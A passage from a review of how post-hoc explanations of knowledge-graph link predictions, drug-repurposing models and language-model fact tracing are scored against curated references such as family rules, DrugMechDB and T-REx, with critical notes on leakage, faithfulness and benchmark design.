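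A fairer comparison would control the number of facts returned. GNNExplainer gives each link a mask value, so a tester could keep only the top one or two. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) argues that length and effectiveness should always be judged together. One explanation beats another only if it is at least as short and at least as effective, and strictly better in one of the two. The paper measures effectiveness by how far a predicted triple falls in the model's ranking when the explanation's facts are removed and the model is retrained. If removing one fact lowers a prediction from 1st place to 16th, and removing two lowers it to 31st, neither explanation beats the other, because the first is shorter and the second is more effective. If recall were used as the measure of effectiveness, neither GNNExplainer nor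 ExplaiNE would beat the other on grandparents, since GNNExplainer finds every expected fact but ExplaiNE returns far fewer facts.

The network also affects the scores. *Impact of Injecting Ground Truth Explanations on Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* added a penalty in training for placing people's vectors far from those in their expected explanations. The explainers then matched the expected answers better, but the network's predictions got worse. So a low score may not be due to the explainer alone, and a change to the network that raises the score may not suit a user who wants good predictions.

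### Several valid explanations

Most family facts have more than one good explanation. Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue therefore built FrenchRoyalty-200k from DBpedia in *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*. It covers six relations (spouse, brother, sister, grandparent, child and parent) and has from three possible explanations for a spouse to nine for a parent.

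Some rules, like the grandparent rule, are always true, but others are only partial explanations. For instance, "Y is a child of X's parent" explains much of why Y is X's brother, but Y might be a sister. If the reasoner applied such a rule freely, it would add false brother links to the graph. Halliwell and colleagues let the reasoner apply partial rules only when the conclusion is already in the graph, so these rules add explanations but no new facts.

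Gandon and colleagues describe the dataset as a graph of more than 200,000 triples, but Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), whose software library *GRAINSACK* includes the dataset, count 12,357 triples about 2,125 people and other entities. The larger number may include the triples stored as explanations.

Forty-two people of 11 nationalities, some of them computer scientists, rated how intuitive each kind of explanation was. Halliwell and colleagues scaled the average ratings to between 0 and 1 and used them as weights in generalized precision and recall, two measures from document retrieval. As originally defined, generalized precision is the total weight of the returned items divided by the number of items returned, and generalized recall is that same total divided by the total weight of all the items that could have been returned. For example, if an explainer returns four items with weights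 of 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, its generalized precision is 1.2/4 = 0.3. If all the valid items together weigh 2.4, its generalized recall is 1.2/2.4 = 0.5.

They also used max-Jaccard, which compares the returned set with each valid explanation and keeps the highest Jaccard similarity. An explainer can therefore get a perfect score by returning any one valid explanation, even an unpopular one.

| Measure, all relations | GNNExplainer | ExplaiNE |
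|---|---|---|
| Generalized precision | 0.110 | 0.173 |
| Generalized recall | 0.121 | 0.200 |
| Generalized F1 | 0.114 | 0.182 |
| Max-Jaccard | 0.110 | 0.174 |

ExplaiNE did better than GNNExplainer on all six relations and all four measures, but both did badly. On spouses, ExplaiNE's score fell from 0.388 on the Royalty datasets to 0.133, and GNNExplainer's from 0.328 to 0.066, even though max-Jaccard is the more lenient measure and the network was nearly as accurate (0.786 against 0.802). This may be because the French network learned all six relations together, so each person had more kinds of links around them and the explainers had more ways to go wrong.

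The ratings reflect which explanations people prefer, which is independent of how the network makes its predictions. If the network predicted a marriage by an unintuitive route, an explainer that reported this correctly would score lower for it. Halliwell and colleagues found that both explainers tended to return explanations with the most common ratings rather than the highest. That is a fault if the aim is to give people an explanation they like, but it may not be if the aim is to report what the network did, since the network was not trained on people's preferences among explanations.

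### When the answer is the prediction reversed

For spouses, successors and predecessors, the expected explanation in the Royalty datasets is a single triple that restates the prediction. Marriage is symmetric, so if A is married to B, then B is married to A. "Has successor" and "has predecessor" are inverses, so A has successor B exactly when B has predecessor A. Each rule has only one condition, so the reasoner can record only one fact.

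This makes the right answer clear, but also very easy to produce. A program that simply swapped the two people, and changed "successor" to "predecessor" where necessary, would have a precision, recall and Jaccard similarity of 1 on all three relations without using the network at all. GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE both did poorly by comparison, but even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that their explanations reflected how the network made its predictions. The network's scoring formula is another complication. Swapping *s* and *o* leaves the sum unchanged, so a network that has learned to give one direction of a marriage a high score will give the other direction the same score.

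Reversed pairs have also caused problems in link prediction. FB15k, a dataset taken from the general knowledge graph Freebase, was once a standard benchmark for the task. Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Latent to Lucid* that many of its test triples were inverses of training triples. Suppose the training set says that a film has a certain actor, and the test asks which film that actor appeared in. A model only has to learn that the two relations are inverses and then look up the answer. This is a form of leakage, in which the training data reveal the test answers. FB15k's successor, FB15k-237, therefore leaves out inverse relations, which reduces it to 237 relations and 310,079 triples. WN18RR did the same for a dataset of links between words, reducing the number of relations from 18 to 11.

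Removing the inverses didn't remove every shortcut. Wehner and colleagues examined correct predictions by TransE, an embedding model, on FB15k-237. Most were links from an entity to itself, such as one joining Kansas City to Kansas City. The model only had to memorize these links, so the surrounding triples contained no pattern for an explainer to find. No explainer they tested did meaningfully better there than random choice.

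They deliberately kept Kinship, a dataset with many inverses, for testing explainers. It records family relationships among 104 members of the Alyawarra people of Australia. They argue that leakage is bad for measuring how well a model predicts, but useful for testing whether an explainer can detect that the model depends on reversed triples. This seems right, provided that the tester has separate evidence that the model does depend on them.

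### LinkLogic and the Mozart family

In *LinkLogic*, Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024) examined an explainer with and without access to the reversed triple. They call their test set the first benchmark for explanations of link predictions, although the Royalty datasets came out three years earlier. The test set uses FB13, a 13-relation subset of Freebase, and contains expected explanations for 6,260 parent-child facts.

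Their explainer, also called LinkLogic, works on an embedding model. To explain why Maria Mozart has the parent Leopold Mozart, it shifts the positions of Maria and Leopold slightly at random, 1,000 times. After each shift it recomputes the score of the predicted link and the scores of nearby paths, which are chains of one or two links. It then fits a regression that predicts the link's score from the path scores:

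$$\min_{\beta_j \ge 0}\; \sum_i \Bigl(y_i - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j$$

Here $y_i$ is the link's score after shift *i*, $x_{ij}$ is the score of path *j*, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that path. The second term pushes most weights to zero. The paths with positive weights, ranked by weight, form the explanation.

The benchmark gives each type of path a confidence of 1 if the path guarantees the parent link and 0.5 if it only supports that link. The path through Maria's sibling Wolfgang, whose parent is Leopold, gets 1 because the benchmark defines siblings as people with the same two parents. The path through her mother Anna, who is married to Leopold, gets 0.5 because a mother's husband need not be the father. Single links from these paths also get credit, which makes the marking generous. "Leopold has the child Wolfgang" gets 1 on its own, though it is relevant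 to Maria only if one also knows that she is Wolfgang's sister.

Kumar-Singh and colleagues compared LinkLogic with a simple baseline that ranks paths by the model's plausibility scores. LinkLogic scored about 40% higher when they counted only the top-ranked path, and the gap narrowed as they counted more paths. It also returned an average of 1.9 paths for true links and 0.2 for false ones, so it rarely produced explanations for false links.

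The benchmark normally leaves out the reversed triple, here "Leopold has the child Maria". When Kumar-Singh and colleagues included it in 895 cases where the child had one sibling, LinkLogic ranked it first 95% of the time. Its average weight was 0.93, against 0.38 for the second-ranked path. When they removed it from the candidates, the explanations became more varied. For Maria, the path through Anna came first, followed by the link from Leopold to Wolfgang.

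The second set of explanations is more interesting to read but probably no more faithful, because removing a triple from LinkLogic's candidates doesn't change the embedding model. If the model relied on the reversed triple before, it still does, and the new explanation leaves out the main reason for the prediction. The new explanation can still score highly, because the benchmark counts the paths through the mother and the brother as correct.

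In another experiment, they retrained the model after adding 4,130 sibling triples, and the explanations began to use the path through the sibling, as hoped. The original model had no sibling relation. One of its explanations for the fact that Anne Frank's parent is Edith Frank included the triple "Anne Frank has spouse Margot Frank", although Margot was Anne's sister. Kumar-Singh and colleagues suggest that the model used "spouse", its only symmetric family relation, as a substitute for "sibling". They found false spouses of this kind in the explanations of 10 facts, and the retrained model correctly identified six of the pairs as siblings.

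If they are right, a test of agreement with the data would reject an explanation that gave a useful clue that the model confuses sisters with spouses.

LinkLogic's own measure of faithfulness is less reassuring than its agreement with the benchmark. For true links, the regression accounted for an average of 29% of the variation in the model's scores, so the explanations left out most of what moved the scores. The data were also split at random, and family links appear in both directions. Kumar-Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the training data therefore included most of the links in at least one direction. The study is thus mainly about explaining facts the model was trained on.

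### Explanations that lie further away

In all these tests, the expected facts are close to the prediction. Each fact in the grandparent rule involves one of the two people in the predicted link. A great-grandparent rule would need three parent facts, and the middle one would involve neither person. ExplaiNE could not find that middle fact when it considers only links that involve one of the two people, and Lonardi and colleagues list several other explainers that can return only a single triple next to the prediction. These explainers would fail a test based on this rule whatever the model had learned.

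Martin, Besold and Kumari (2023), in *FRUNI and FTREE Synthetic Knowledge Graphs for Evaluating Explainability*, created two artificial datasets to expose this kind of failure and tested four explainers on them. FRUNI describes relationships among university students, and FTREE describes family trees. Hand-written rules generate the facts to predict, and some of the predictions depend on links that are not directly connected to them. The tester can set the size of the graph and the amount of noise, and so check whether an explainer fails only on noisy data or also on clean data. An artificial graph also has fewer accidental regularities than a real one, so the model is less likely to have found a good reason that isn't in the rules. But a good score is only weak evidence of how the explainer would do on real facts.

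Nobody rated the FRUNI and FTREE explanations. Barile and colleagues assume that they are valuable because the rules describe their domains accurately, and use the human ratings from FrenchRoyalty-200k to check whether language models can replace human raters. They also note that the method used to build FrenchRoyalty-200k scales poorly because it takes so much manual work. Someone has to think of every rule, and then people have to judge every kind of explanation. This is manageable for six family relationships, but few fields have rules as dependable as "a parent's parent is a grandparent".

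## How well do explanations of drug predictions match curated drug mechanisms?

Reference works describe the mechanisms that pharmacologists have worked out for many drugs, although no general rule yields a drug's mechanism in the way that "a parent's parent is a grandparent" yields a grandparent. Benazepril, for example, treats high blood pressure. The body converts it to benazeprilat, which inhibits an enzyme called ACE. Levels of the hormone angiotensin II then fall, the kidneys reabsorb less sodium, and the body retains less water.

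Each of these steps can be written as a triple, so the whole mechanism forms a path through a knowledge graph from the drug to the disease. Models trained on such graphs predict which drugs treat which diseases, usually to find new uses for existing drugs. The explanation of a prediction is one or a few paths through genes, proteins and biological processes. If curators have recorded the drug's mechanism as a path, a tester can compare the explanation with it.

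### How curators write a reference path

*DrugMechDB* (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues, 2023) presents a hand-curated database of such paths. Its first complete version covers 4,583 pairs of a drug and a disease it treats, linked by 5,666 paths. The pairs come from the drug database DrugCentral. For each pair, the curators mainly read the mechanism section of the drug's entry in DrugBank or the drug's description in Inxight Drugs, two other drug databases. They also used review articles, protein and pathway databases, and Wikipedia articles whose references they had checked. They excluded papers that report experimental results because they wanted only well-established information.

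The curators then turn the prose into a directed path in which causes come before effects. They drop details that add little and merge a series of related steps into one broader step. If a drug acts in several ways at once, the path branches. These rules make the records more consistent, but curators still have to use judgement. For example, two curators could differ on whether to merge the sodium and water steps for benazepril without either being wrong.

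In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for 1,000 mechanisms that DrugMechDB covers. Only 37% of the intermediate nodes matched the reference, but when they reduced the paths to the matching nodes, 90% of the links agreed in direction. They attributed the low node score to different ways of expressing the same mechanism. When the prompt also named the entities next to the disease in the reference path, the match on the remaining nodes rose to 51%, probably because the hint indicated which version they wanted. Some of GPT-4o's answers may have been wrong, but an explanation can miss many of the reference nodes and still describe the right mechanism.

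### Fitting reference paths onto another graph

The model's knowledge graph usually differs from the one the curators used, which causes more trouble. Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026), in *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, trained a GraphSAGE network on NeDRex, a biomedical graph with about 413,000 nodes and 8.8 million links. Their explainer, XAIPath, lists every path between the drug and the disease up to a chosen length. It gives the network one path at a time in place of the whole graph and ranks the paths by how strongly the network still predicts that the drug treats the disease. A graph of four or five nodes is unlike anything in the network's training data, so some of these scores may be erratic.

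The evaluation used 464 short explanations from the 4,846 reference explanations then in DrugMechDB. Longer paths take a lot of computation to find. Between the drug albiglutide and diabetes, XAIPath found 33 paths with a maximum length of 4, 289 with a maximum of 5, and 892,956 with a maximum of 6. The last search took about 44 hours.

Even the short references needed editing. DrugMechDB often links a protein directly to a disease, whereas NeDRex connects them through a gene. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues therefore inserted the gene nodes by hand, changing "drug, protein, disease" to "drug, protein, gene, disease". They also replaced some protein families with corresponding entities and removed anatomical structures and biological processes that had no substitute. They believed this preserved the core of each mechanism. That seems reasonable for the molecular steps, but the same editing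 would remove sodium reabsorption and water retention from the benazepril path, which explain most of the fall in blood pressure.

The XAIPath evaluation used 341 of the edited references, but NeDRex contained only 82 of the paths, so the scores cover less than 2% of DrugMechDB. XAIPath ranked the reference path first in 52% of the 82 cases and in the top ten in 67%. The 52% is a good result if each pair has dozens of candidate paths, since a random choice among 33 would be right 3% of the time, but it is less impressive for pairs with only a few.

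A faster version of XAIPath leaves out nodes with more than 1,000 neighbours and groups similar paths, so that it examines only the best group in detail. It lost 20 of the references, and in the remaining 62 cases it ranked the reference first 71% of the time. In a control run by Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues, the original version scored 70% on the same 62 cases, so almost all of the improvement came from dropping cases on which the original version did worse. They attribute the improvement to better ranking instead. If the 20 lost references count as failures, the faster version's score is 54%.

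### Scoring links rather than paths

Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning*, avoided matching whole paths. Their system, DBR-X, makes predictions and explains them. Given a drug, it finds the 15 drugs with the most similar kinds of relations and collects the chains that connect them to the diseases they treat, such as drug to gene to pathway to disease. It then looks for chains of the same kinds that start from the given drug and combines them into a small graph. A graph neural network ranks the diseases in that graph by how closely they resemble the diseases the similar drugs treat. DBR-X ranked the correct disease first 28% of the time, more often than the other systems in the comparison.

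To explain a prediction, DBR-X keeps the network fixed and learns a mask *M* over the links, much as GNNExplainer does. It minimises

$$L(M) = L_{\text{prediction}}(M) + L_{\text{path}}(M)$$

The first term grows when the mask changes the network's vector for the disease. The second favours links that form a coherent chain from drug to disease, especially through nodes with a moderate number of links. Nodes with very many links often stand for general processes, and those with very few may be noise.

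To compare explanations with DrugMechDB, the tester treats each link's mask value as its score and counts links in the reference path as correct and all others as wrong. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a link in the reference path scores higher than a link outside it. On 20 samples, DBR-X had a larger area than all three baselines: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer (which trains a second network to produce the masks) and PaGE-Link (which also favours paths). Each baseline worked on the same kind of small graph as DBR-X, which makes the comparison fairer. At each cut-off, DBR-X also recovered nearly twice the share of reference links that the baselines did. It eventually recovered all of them, while the baselines levelled off at 35–40%.

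The test used only 20 samples. The experiment that varied λ, the setting that controls the preference for moderately connected nodes, also used 20. If these were the same samples, λ was chosen to suit the test, which gave DBR-X an advantage.

An explanation can also be poor despite a large area under the curve, because a small graph may contain hundreds of links and a mechanism only a few. Suppose a graph has 5 reference links and 1,000 others, and each reference link has a higher mask value than 95% of the others. The area is 0.95, but about 50 of the other links rank above every reference link. A pharmacologist who read only the top ten links would see none of the mechanism.

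Full recovery also covers only the reference links that are in the graph, because a mask can't give weight to a missing link. Many reference links may be missing. When Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues compared DrugMechDB with MechRepoNet, a graph that combines 18 data sources, they found only 2,924 of DrugMechDB's 10,184 distinct associations (28.71%) in it. DBR-X used MIND, which is apparently MechRepoNet with drug indications added.

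### Finding a mechanism without explaining a predictor

XAIPath and DBR-X start from a trained network's prediction and look for what supports it. Other systems in the same literature report similar scores, but they look for a plausible mechanism without explaining any separate predictor's decision.

One of these is REx, from Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*. REx trains an agent to walk through the graph from a drug. The agent's reward is zero unless it reaches the right disease, and otherwise depends on how specific the nodes along the way are. In the basic version, the specificity of a node *v* is its information content,

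$$IC(v) = -\log\frac{\deg(v)}{|\mathcal{G}|}$$

where deg(*v*) is the number of links at the node and |𝒢| is the number of triples in the graph. With natural logarithms and 2 million triples, a node with 100 links scores 9.9 and a node with 20,000 links scores 4.6. REx therefore steers away from general concepts, as DBR-X does.

Nunes and colleagues call the first part of the reward "fidelity", meaning that the path reaches the disease, not that it is faithful to a model. The agent can also make predictions, since the diseases it reaches can serve as a ranking. In that case the path shows the route the agent took, but not why it preferred one step to another. If another model had made the prediction, the path would explain nothing about that model.

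REx found 12 types of path in Hetionet, a graph of drugs, genes and diseases, and 8 of them were consistent with those in a 2017 study by Himmelstein and colleagues. (Nunes and colleagues discuss "the remaining 5", although 12 minus 8 is 4.) This is a much looser test than a comparison with DrugMechDB, because a path type gives only the kinds of nodes and relations. A path through the wrong gene has the same type as a path through the right one. The reference isn't independent either, because Himmelstein's group built Hetionet and derived the path types from it. In *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026) recommend checking for overlap between the training data and the reference before counting agreement as external evidence, and REx would have trouble passing that check.

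*LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi, 2026) presents TESSERA, which takes both the drug and the disease as given. A language model rates the possible next steps from the drug and compares partly built paths with one another. The tree search then explores the branches with good ratings more. The search assumes from the start that the drug works, so there is no prediction to explain.

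Jakhar and colleagues tested TESSERA on 15 drug–disease pairs, using three language models to judge the partial paths. The graph consisted of all DrugMechDB records merged into one network of 5,128 nodes and 10,064 links, so no reference links were missing. Using this graph also makes the search easier, because a node has only two outgoing links on average and every link comes from some drug's curated mechanism.

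| Comparison with the drug's own record | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Links | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Complete paths | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The scores are lower for links than for nodes partly because each middle node belongs to two links. If a search replaces one middle node in a chain of five, four nodes still match, but only two of the four links do, and the complete path doesn't match. When Jakhar and colleagues counted only links between two nodes in the drug's own record, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.86. So TESSERA usually connected the right nodes correctly, and most of its unmatched links led to or from a node that wasn't in the record.

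The four headline results are therefore answers to different questions:

| System | Whose prediction it explains | Cases | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAIPath | a trained network's | 82 reference paths | the network responds most strongly to the curated path |
| DBR-X | its own network's | 20 samples | the mask gives curated links the most weight |
| REx | no separate predictor's | 12 path types | the agent's routes have familiar forms |
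| TESSERA | nobody's | 15 pairs | the search can recover a known mechanism |

Only XAIPath and DBR-X produce explanations that can be faithful or unfaithful to a predictor. A perfect score for TESSERA would make it useful to pharmacologists, but would not show why a drug-prediction model had chosen the drug.

### Errors and new hypotheses

A path that isn't in the reference may be a different wording of the same mechanism, a real mechanism that the curators didn't record, or a mistake. The scores usually don't distinguish between these cases. In the DBR-X comparison, every link outside the DrugMechDB path counts as wrong. In the XAIPath comparison, the method loses a hit when a sound alternative ranks above the reference.

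Outside the scoring, the same groups are more willing to accept unlisted paths. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues use DBR-X to suggest bitolterol, an asthma drug, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The explanation runs through the β2-adrenergic receptor, and they cite supporting studies in which drugs that activate this receptor increased muscle growth. Nunes and colleagues treat REx's unlisted path types as possible new hypotheses, but most of these are near-duplicates of listed types, with "palliates" in place of "treats".

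Jakhar and colleagues examined the explanations most closely, taking one for each of the 15 pairs. In 12, TESSERA had added signalling or regulatory steps, and in 9 it had inserted a symptom or other visible trait before the disease. For benazepril, the explanation matched the record as far as angiotensin II, but then went through the hormone aldosterone instead of sodium and water retention. TESSERA also inserted "hypertension" just before "hypertensive disorder". The explanation scored zero for complete paths, although aldosterone belongs to the same hormonal system as angiotensin II and "hypertension" is practically a synonym for "hypertensive disorder". Jakhar and colleagues found that the direction of effect was right in all 15 explanations.

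This supports their view that many of the misses are valid alternatives, but the check was rather easy to pass. Every link in the merged graph comes from some curated mechanism, so even a badly chosen path would be made of accepted facts. A harder check would mix TESSERA's unlisted paths with random paths of the same length from the same graph and have pharmacologists rate their plausibility without knowing which are which. If the random paths scored nearly as well, plausibility would be a poor reason to call an unlisted path a hypothesis.

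For a larger graph with no reference paths, Jakhar and colleagues had three language models rate the explanations. The average scores were around 3.8 out of 5 for biological plausibility and 2.4 for conciseness. The models' ratings agreed closely, but the same models had guided the search, so their ratings may be biased toward the explanations it found.

No rating can establish whether a new mechanism is real. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* (Bertl and Sinno, 2026) distinguishes plausible mechanisms, which are consistent with known biology, from those confirmed by experiments or clinical data. By this standard, the bitolterol path is a plausible hypothesis. It would be confirmed only if someone showed that the drug helps and that it works through that receptor.

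### Whether a preference for mechanisms costs faithfulness

DBR-X's mask favours paths, an approach taken from *PaGE-Link*. In that paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) decided in advance that a good explanation consists of short paths without highly connected nodes. In their example, a shop recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who bought a vanilla cookie. A path through "vanilla" is informative, but one through "grocery" is not, because nearly everything in the shop is a grocery.

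But if the model did rely on "grocery", an explainer that avoids highly connected nodes would give a better reason than the one the model used. This could easily happen with drugs. Allemailem and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation may emphasise hubs or heavily studied entities rather than a disease-specific mechanism, because the model has learned to use them. XAIPath, which does not explicitly favour mechanisms, sometimes gives such explanations. Its top path for one prediction shows only that a chemically similar drug already treats the disease. Another, for the cancer drug capecitabine and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, has no apparent biological or logical basis. Neither path would match a curated mechanism, but both might accurately describe how the network made its prediction.

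A preference for mechanism-like paths can raise an explainer's agreement with DrugMechDB regardless of what the model relied on. For example, tuning λ in DBR-X changes the area under the ROC curve but not the network, so part of the agreement comes from the explainer's preference for such paths.

DBR-X's deletion and insertion tests are the best available evidence on whether this reduced faithfulness. In the deletion test, Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues removed 10% of the links at a time, starting with those with the highest mask values, and measured how far the network's vector for the disease moved. Removing DBR-X's top links moved the vector sharply. The PaGE-Link baseline came close, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which have no preference for paths, were worse at identifying the links that mattered. The methods ranked in the same order on the insertion test, which keeps only the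 top links. DBR-X's masks were also the most stable when random links were added to the graph, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the old and new mask values, compared with 0.75 for PaGE-Link.

These results count against a large trade-off. If the preference for paths had led DBR-X to choose attractive but irrelevant links, removing them should have had less effect than removing GNNExplainer's choices. But two features of the study weaken this evidence. First, a path from the drug to the disease must end with a link at the disease, and these links feed directly into the vector that the test measures. An explainer that favours complete paths may therefore do well on the test even if the rest of the path is wrong. Second, DBR-X's network only receives chains of the kinds that explain similar drugs, so it has fewer opportunities to rely on something unlike a mechanism. A network that uses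 the whole graph might show a larger trade-off.

A more direct test would hold the network fixed, vary λ, switch the path term off, and plot agreement with the curated mechanisms alongside the deletion result. The published λ curve covers only agreement. If a setting raised agreement but removing its top links changed the prediction less, the explainer would be matching the curated mechanisms better by representing the network less accurately.

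XAIPath's removal test suggests another problem, which is that a path could match a drug's curated mechanism exactly and still account for little of the prediction. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues removed the top-ranked path (about three links) for each of 3,480 drug–disease pairs, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.991 to 0.945. They conclude that the paths are necessary for maintaining performance. The paths did matter, but the network still separated true from false pairs very well without them, so it must have relied on much else. For the ten drugs ranked highest for malaria, removing the top path lowered the prediction score by an average of 5.33%, and for one of them by only 0.05%, so that drug's top path accounted for almost none of its prediction.

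## Can linked facts test explanations of language models?

The explainers for drug predictions choose links from a graph that the model took as input. A language model such as ChatGPT learned from text, so its answers need a different form of explanation. One form identifies the passages in the training text that led to the answer. Another is the reason the model writes alongside its answer.

### Finding the sentences that state a fact

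Using linked data as a reference for training passages requires knowing which passages state which triples. In *T-REx*, Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) automatically made 11 million matches between Wikidata triples and sentences from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. Their software first marks the people, places and other entities in each sentence and gives them identifiers. In the simplest method, a sentence counts as stating a triple if it mentions both the subject and the object.

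Matching can pair a sentence with triples it doesn't express. Given a sentence about David Bowie's birth in Brixton, London, to Margaret Mary and Haywood Stenton, the simplest method correctly finds his birthplace and parents, but it also matches the sentence with triples about his parents' divorce and his mother's death in London. A stricter method requires the name of the relation to appear as well. A third assumes that every sentence in an article is about the article's subject, and looks for triples that join this subject to something in the sentence. Crowd workers checked 2,600 matches and found the simplest method 88% accurate, the stricter one 95.7% and the third 97.8%. For the relation "capital", the simplest method was right only 40% of the time, because "Dublin, Ireland" contains both names but doesn't indicate that one place is the capital of the other.

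These figures cover only the matches the software made, so they don't show how many sentences it missed. Even the most accurate method produces some odd matches. In a sample record on the *T-REx* project page, it matches "Andorra has the official language Catalan" with the article's first sentence, where the word "Catalan" only introduces the country's Catalan name. A later sentence states the official language.

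In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled all of English Wikipedia with Wikidata identifiers and trained 12 language models on it. Their labels cover indirect mentions, so a search for the Buffalo Bills also finds passages that call them only "the team". Searching by identifier kept precision above 97%, whereas precision for word searches fell as low as 27%. But a passage that mentions an entity may not state the fact in question.

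### Tracing an answer to its source

Fact tracing means finding the training examples from which a model learned a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the first benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They hid one entity in each T-REx sentence, trained the language model mT5 to fill the gap, and then asked it for the same facts in different words. The reference explanation for each answer was the set of T-REx sentences matched with the fact.

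One of the explainers they tested was TracIn, which compares gradients. The gradient of the model's error on a text gives the direction in which training on that text pushes the model's weights. If a training sentence *z* and a question *q* (with its answer) push the weights the same way, training on the sentence should have made the answer more probable. TracIn adds up this similarity over several points *k* in training:

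$$\text{influence}(z,q) = \sum_k \nabla L(q,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

Here *L* is the error and $\theta_k$ are the weights at point *k*. For comparison, Akyürek and colleagues used BM25, a standard search method that ranks sentences by the words they share with the question, without using the model.

They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the first correct sentence comes top, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.78, TracIn at best 0.62, and a method that compares the model's internal representations at best 0.64. BM25 has kept its lead with newer models. In *DATE-LM* (2025), it found 78% of the supporting examples within its top 50 for the model Pythia-1b, while the best method that used the model found 23%.

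One possible reason is that mT5 had already been trained on all of Wikipedia. If a model can reproduce a fact before the experiment starts, training on new sentences that state the fact may change the model too little for TracIn to detect. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also invented 5,000 entities with names like "entity-4" and assigned random relations between them. TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 on these facts, and BM25 scored 0.88. However, they had also given each entity several names, which makes word matching harder, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal came from the facts being new.

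### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended the test to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text. Their version of *TRAK* (2023), another gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when searching for the right sentences among 300 distractors, but only 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences.

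Their own method, TrackStar, also compares gradients, with corrections that stop long passages and stock phrases from dominating. They tested the methods on 5,415 facts, using prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". Another language model judged whether each passage that a method returned stated the fact. To measure a passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and calculated how much more probable the right answer became.

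| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (compares meanings of texts) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had over twice the effect on the answer. In a smaller test on T-REx sentences, even the reference sentences raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar selected.

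Many of the influential passages supported the answer indirectly. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from an Ethiopian first name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

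The influence score gave TrackStar an advantage, though, because the score measures nearly what TrackStar estimates, which is the effect of a small training step on the finished model. The score may also be low for a passage that taught the model the fact early in training, because the model has already learned it.

Retraining avoids both problems. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mention both entities of a fact. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the entities, unless that entity was very common. The first model got roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the text right, and the second failed on only 261 of these. It still got about 400 right without the sentences that a reference explanation would name. Some of those may be lucky guesses, because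 the test was multiple choice, and the filter probably missed some sentences. Even so, a sentence that states a fact is often unnecessary for the model to get that fact right.

For each of the 261 facts that depended on the removed text, Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten sentences with the most estimated influence. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both entities, and 66% mentioned just one. This is partly because the explainer adjusts for length in a way that favours very short texts, and 22% of the sentences it selected were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." But some of the sentences with one entity may have mattered, since the retraining also left out many of those.

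This is a serious problem for using linked facts as the reference. BM25 gets the best score without consulting the model, so the score can't be measuring faithfulness. The Royalty datasets have the same weakness, since a program that reversed the triple would have scored perfectly. An explainer that correctly reported the passage about the professor would score lower for it. The gap between passages that state a fact and passages that influence the model may be narrower in today's much larger models, because Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text.

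Invented facts are a better reference. Every fact in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) is fictitious, so the model can only have learned it from the documents that state it. A match is then some evidence of what the model learned from, but this kind of test can't use real linked data.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can state its own reason for a decision. This isn't strictly a post hoc explanation, since no separate procedure produces it, but it takes much less computation and is what most users see. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such reasons on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Linked data depends on this step, because records in two datasets can share an identifier only after someone has established that they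 describe the same entity.

They gave pairs of records from ten datasets to ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B. Each model had to answer yes or no, score the importance of every field or word, and propose a counterfactual, a changed pair of records that would reverse its answer. For a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, a sensible explanation would give the model number a high score, and a sensible counterfactual would change D850 to D750. One prompt contained only instructions, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third included ten worked examples.

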